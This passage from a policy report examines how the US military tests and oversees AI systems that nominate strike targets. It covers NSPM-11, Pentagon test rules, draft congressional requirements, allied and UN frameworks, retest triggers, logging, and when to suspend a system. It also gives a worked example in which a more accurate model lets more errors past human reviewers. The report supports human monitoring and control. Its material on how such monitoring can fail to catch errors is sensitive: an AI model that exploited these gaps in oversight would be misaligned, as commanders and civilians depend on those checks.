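The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version should contain. The White House wants AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Robustness" includes holding up outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than many specifications require. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This comes close to human control as testers would measure it, but the definition has no time limit, so testers would have to add one.

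Opinions differed on how much the rewrite would change. One expert told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policy debates, thought 90 days was enough only for modest revisions. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official and co-wrote the West Point study of automation bias, told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. His argument is weaker for decision support, because a strike on a wrongly nominated target can go exactly to plan, which makes the system's unreliability less obvious than that of a weapon that misses.

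### New models within 30 days

A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in a statute. The manual is department policy, so the board could presumably waive its demand for a human-machine teaming evaluation. It could not waive tests that Congress has written into law. (Kane and Chaudhry attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11 as well, but the memorandum only asks for the newest models "without delay".)

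The offices that would carry out these checks are short of people and money. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to a congressional audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In May, the department raised the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, and each can release new models on its own schedule.

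There is still a good case for speed. By the time a year-long test certifies a model, the supplier has long since replaced it, and operators have spent the year using an older one that may make more mistakes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months, and that its drafters have to consider what adversaries are introducing. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the current approach, but they think many of the old barriers were long overdue for removal. They object that the Pentagon hasn't built the staff and test facilities to replace those barriers. They add that haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then stop using it.

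Thirty days may be long enough for a serious test. The six-condition design described earlier needed 18 crews and about 330 simulator hours. One simulator running 11 hours a day could fit that into 30 days if the cases, crews and passing scores were ready on the first day. The test would take 72 reviewers away from their jobs for about 18 hours each, and the next model might arrive a month later. A permanent test unit with a stock of unused cases could keep up with much of this testing, though probably not for eight suppliers at once. Cutting the test office makes the deadline harder to meet safely.

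NSPM-11 calls for rigorous testing and names the officials who must write the test methods. It doesn't specify who must test each system before use, or provide money for that testing.

### What Congress may add

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defense bill. As Liang describes it, the systems it covers would have to:

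- let human operators supervise them
- include ways to intervene or terminate their actions
- include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection

The Pentagon would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The operational test office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt. A separate section requires a study of whether AI is eroding essential military skills, which matters for any fail-safe that relies on people taking over manually.

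The committee drew partly on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to NOTUS, the committee's text would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would cover decision support, which the current directive does not, but the text does not define the phrase.

The requirements for records and near-miss reports may be the most useful of the rules. An investigator who has the record as it stood on the day of a strike can tell whether a reviewer saw an old date and ignored it or never saw a date. Near-miss reports would show how often people intervene and how late they do it. The requirement to provide a means of intervention is weaker, because a stop button satisfies it even if no crew could press it in time.

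None of this was law when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8. Negotiators had worked from the committee's version and a bill the House passed on July 22. The House committee's draft had been much less detailed, telling the Pentagon to update its directive and leaving most of the specifics to the department. The Senate committee's announcement does not mention the AI provisions, which may have been changed or dropped. The table of contents of the negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), does list sections on deputy directors for the operational test office and on an alternative test pathway for selected programs.

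### Britain, NATO, the UN and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936*, its internal directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, so it covers decision support systems whether or not they count as weapons. Projects have to name accountable people, assess ethical risks, and test and monitor systems throughout their lives. Each project sets its own passing score, as in the American manual.

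NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for testing within well-defined uses and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The alliance leaves the tests largely to its members.

The UN talks among government experts, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, were due to feed into a review conference in November 2026. The draft the experts discussed in 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context. It dealt with weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it would not cover the review cell. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a binding rule.

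The United States and China made a much narrower affirmation in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation sets no test, and it doesn't apply to the review cell because it doesn't cover conventional strikes.

| Text | Does it reach decision support? | Test or principle? |
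|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 | Yes, except generative AI and reinforcement learning | Test, with no passing score |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not if the software only nominates | Principle on human judgment, plus required testing and senior review |
| Senate committee's 2027 text | Partly, through its rule on planning attacks | Required features and testing, but not law by December 8 |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Required assurance, with standards set by each project |
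| NATO principles | Yes | Principle |
| UN draft | No | Principle, still under negotiation in 2025 |
| US-Chinese affirmation of 2024 | No, only the decision to use nuclear weapons | Principle |

### Changes that void a test

A test result belongs to one version of the software, used by people with a certain training for a certain job. Under the Department of Defense manual, programs have to plan for this. They must monitor changes in design and environment, decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test, and reassess performance when sensors, data feeds or threats change. Crew changes are not on the manual's list, and each program writes its own triggers. For the review cell, the triggers might be:

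| Change | Earlier evidence that no longer holds | Least that testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model: new version, supplier or threshold | Where the errors fall, and whether reviewers expect them there | Recorded cases, then a team test using errors that the new version makes |
| Data: new sensor, feed or database | Catch rates for errors that depend on that source | The normal and old-data conditions |
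| Interface: for example, a confidence figure moves to the first screen | Catch rates, false rejections and recall times | Normal and overload conditions |
| Crew: a shorter course or fewer reviewers | All team results, though the machine's own scores stand | Normal and overload conditions, with new crews |
| Mission: new region, enemy or type of target | Nearly everything | The whole matrix, with full checks of every nomination until then |

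If engineers adjust the threshold slightly every week, no single change may seem to justify a test, but after ten weeks the cell is working with a substantially different system. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last version that crews tested, rather than with the previous week's.

Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone, which makes every retest trigger useless. NSPM-11 requires contracts or other safeguards that stop a company from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is meant to stop companies from switching systems off, but it could be just as valuable for testing if approval depends on a retest.

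### A more accurate model that lets more errors through

Suppose the review cell has learned where its machine makes mistakes. Of the 60 nominations an hour, 40 are buildings and partly hidden vehicles, and these include 2.8 of the three wrong nominations. The other 20 are vehicles in the open, which include the other 0.2. The four reviewers sensibly spend their 40 full checks on the first group and glance at the second.

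The supplier then delivers an update that raises the machine's accuracy from 95% to 97%. The machine is now much better at buildings, but it mistakes some farm machinery in open fields for missile launchers, which it did not do before, and the reviewers do not change how they work.

| Each hour | Old model | New model, same habits | New model, checks reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 40 buildings and hidden vehicles | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
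| Wrong among the 20 vehicles in the open | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Total wrong | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong ones passed | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Share of wrong ones caught | 76% | 33% | 73% |

The updated machine makes 40% fewer errors, but the cell lets two-thirds more errors through. A test of the machine alone would support the update. A team test that reused the old seeded errors might support it too, because reviewers would still be good at finding mislabeled buildings. The ordinary logs would also look reassuring, with rejections falling from about 6.4 an hour to 4.9.

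In the last column, the reviewers fully check all 20 vehicles in the open and a random 20 of the other 40. The cell then passes fewer wrong nominations than before the update. Rejecting the new model would therefore be a mistake, but so would installing it before anyone knew how its errors differed from the old model's. Engineers could find out by running both versions on last month's recorded imagery and having analysts examine the nominations on which the two disagree. Analysts would also need to examine a sample on which both agree, since both may be wrong. Reviewers could then practice on the new errors before the switch.

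### What to record, and when to stop

If the cell skipped that comparison, random checks could still expose the problem. Suppose the reviewers work around the clock and fully check one randomly chosen vehicle in the open each hour, for 168 checks a week. They would find about 1.3 wrong nominations a week with the old model and 9.4 with the new one.

They would also reject about 16 correct nominations with either model, so total rejections would rise only from 18 to 25. The increase in errors will be hard to see unless someone establishes which rejections were correct. The cell could then adopt a rule that five or more confirmed errors in a week trigger full checks of every vehicle in the open. Chance alone would trigger these checks in about 1% of weeks with the old model, compared with about 96% of weeks with the new one. Even so, the cell would have passed about 200 wrong nominations during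 the first week, some 80 more than with the old model, so the comparison should come before the switch.

For each nomination, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model, threshold and database
- what was on the reviewer's screen, including warnings and the age of the records
- which evidence the reviewer opened, and when
- the decision, any override or recall, and who made it
- what later evidence showed about the target

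The second item has to be a copy. If the log only points to a database entry that a clerk corrects after the strike, investigators will see a warning or date that the reviewer never had. The last item will often be missing, particularly for targets that nobody struck, so the log can't take the place of tests whose answers are known.

Restricting a system makes sense if its errors are confined to cases that people or software can recognize, such as vehicles in the open or records past an age limit. The cell can check those cases fully or stop accepting them. Commanders should withdraw the system altogether if nobody can tell which outputs are affected, if the stop or recall function fails, or if it nominates objects in places the commander has ruled out. A single nomination on hospital grounds is enough for a suspension, because a block that should always work has failed.

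The manual asks testers to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. Going back to an earlier version is often the quickest remedy, but it again changes where the system makes errors, so reviewers who had learned to watch the open fields would have to return to checking buildings. A company that serves its model over a network may also have retired the earlier version, so the contract should require the supplier to keep the last tested version running.

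The supervisor on duty should be able to suspend the machine without asking the program office, and restarting it should require approval from someone who has seen the evidence. Otherwise, staff under pressure to produce more targets could restart the machine before anyone has found the fault.
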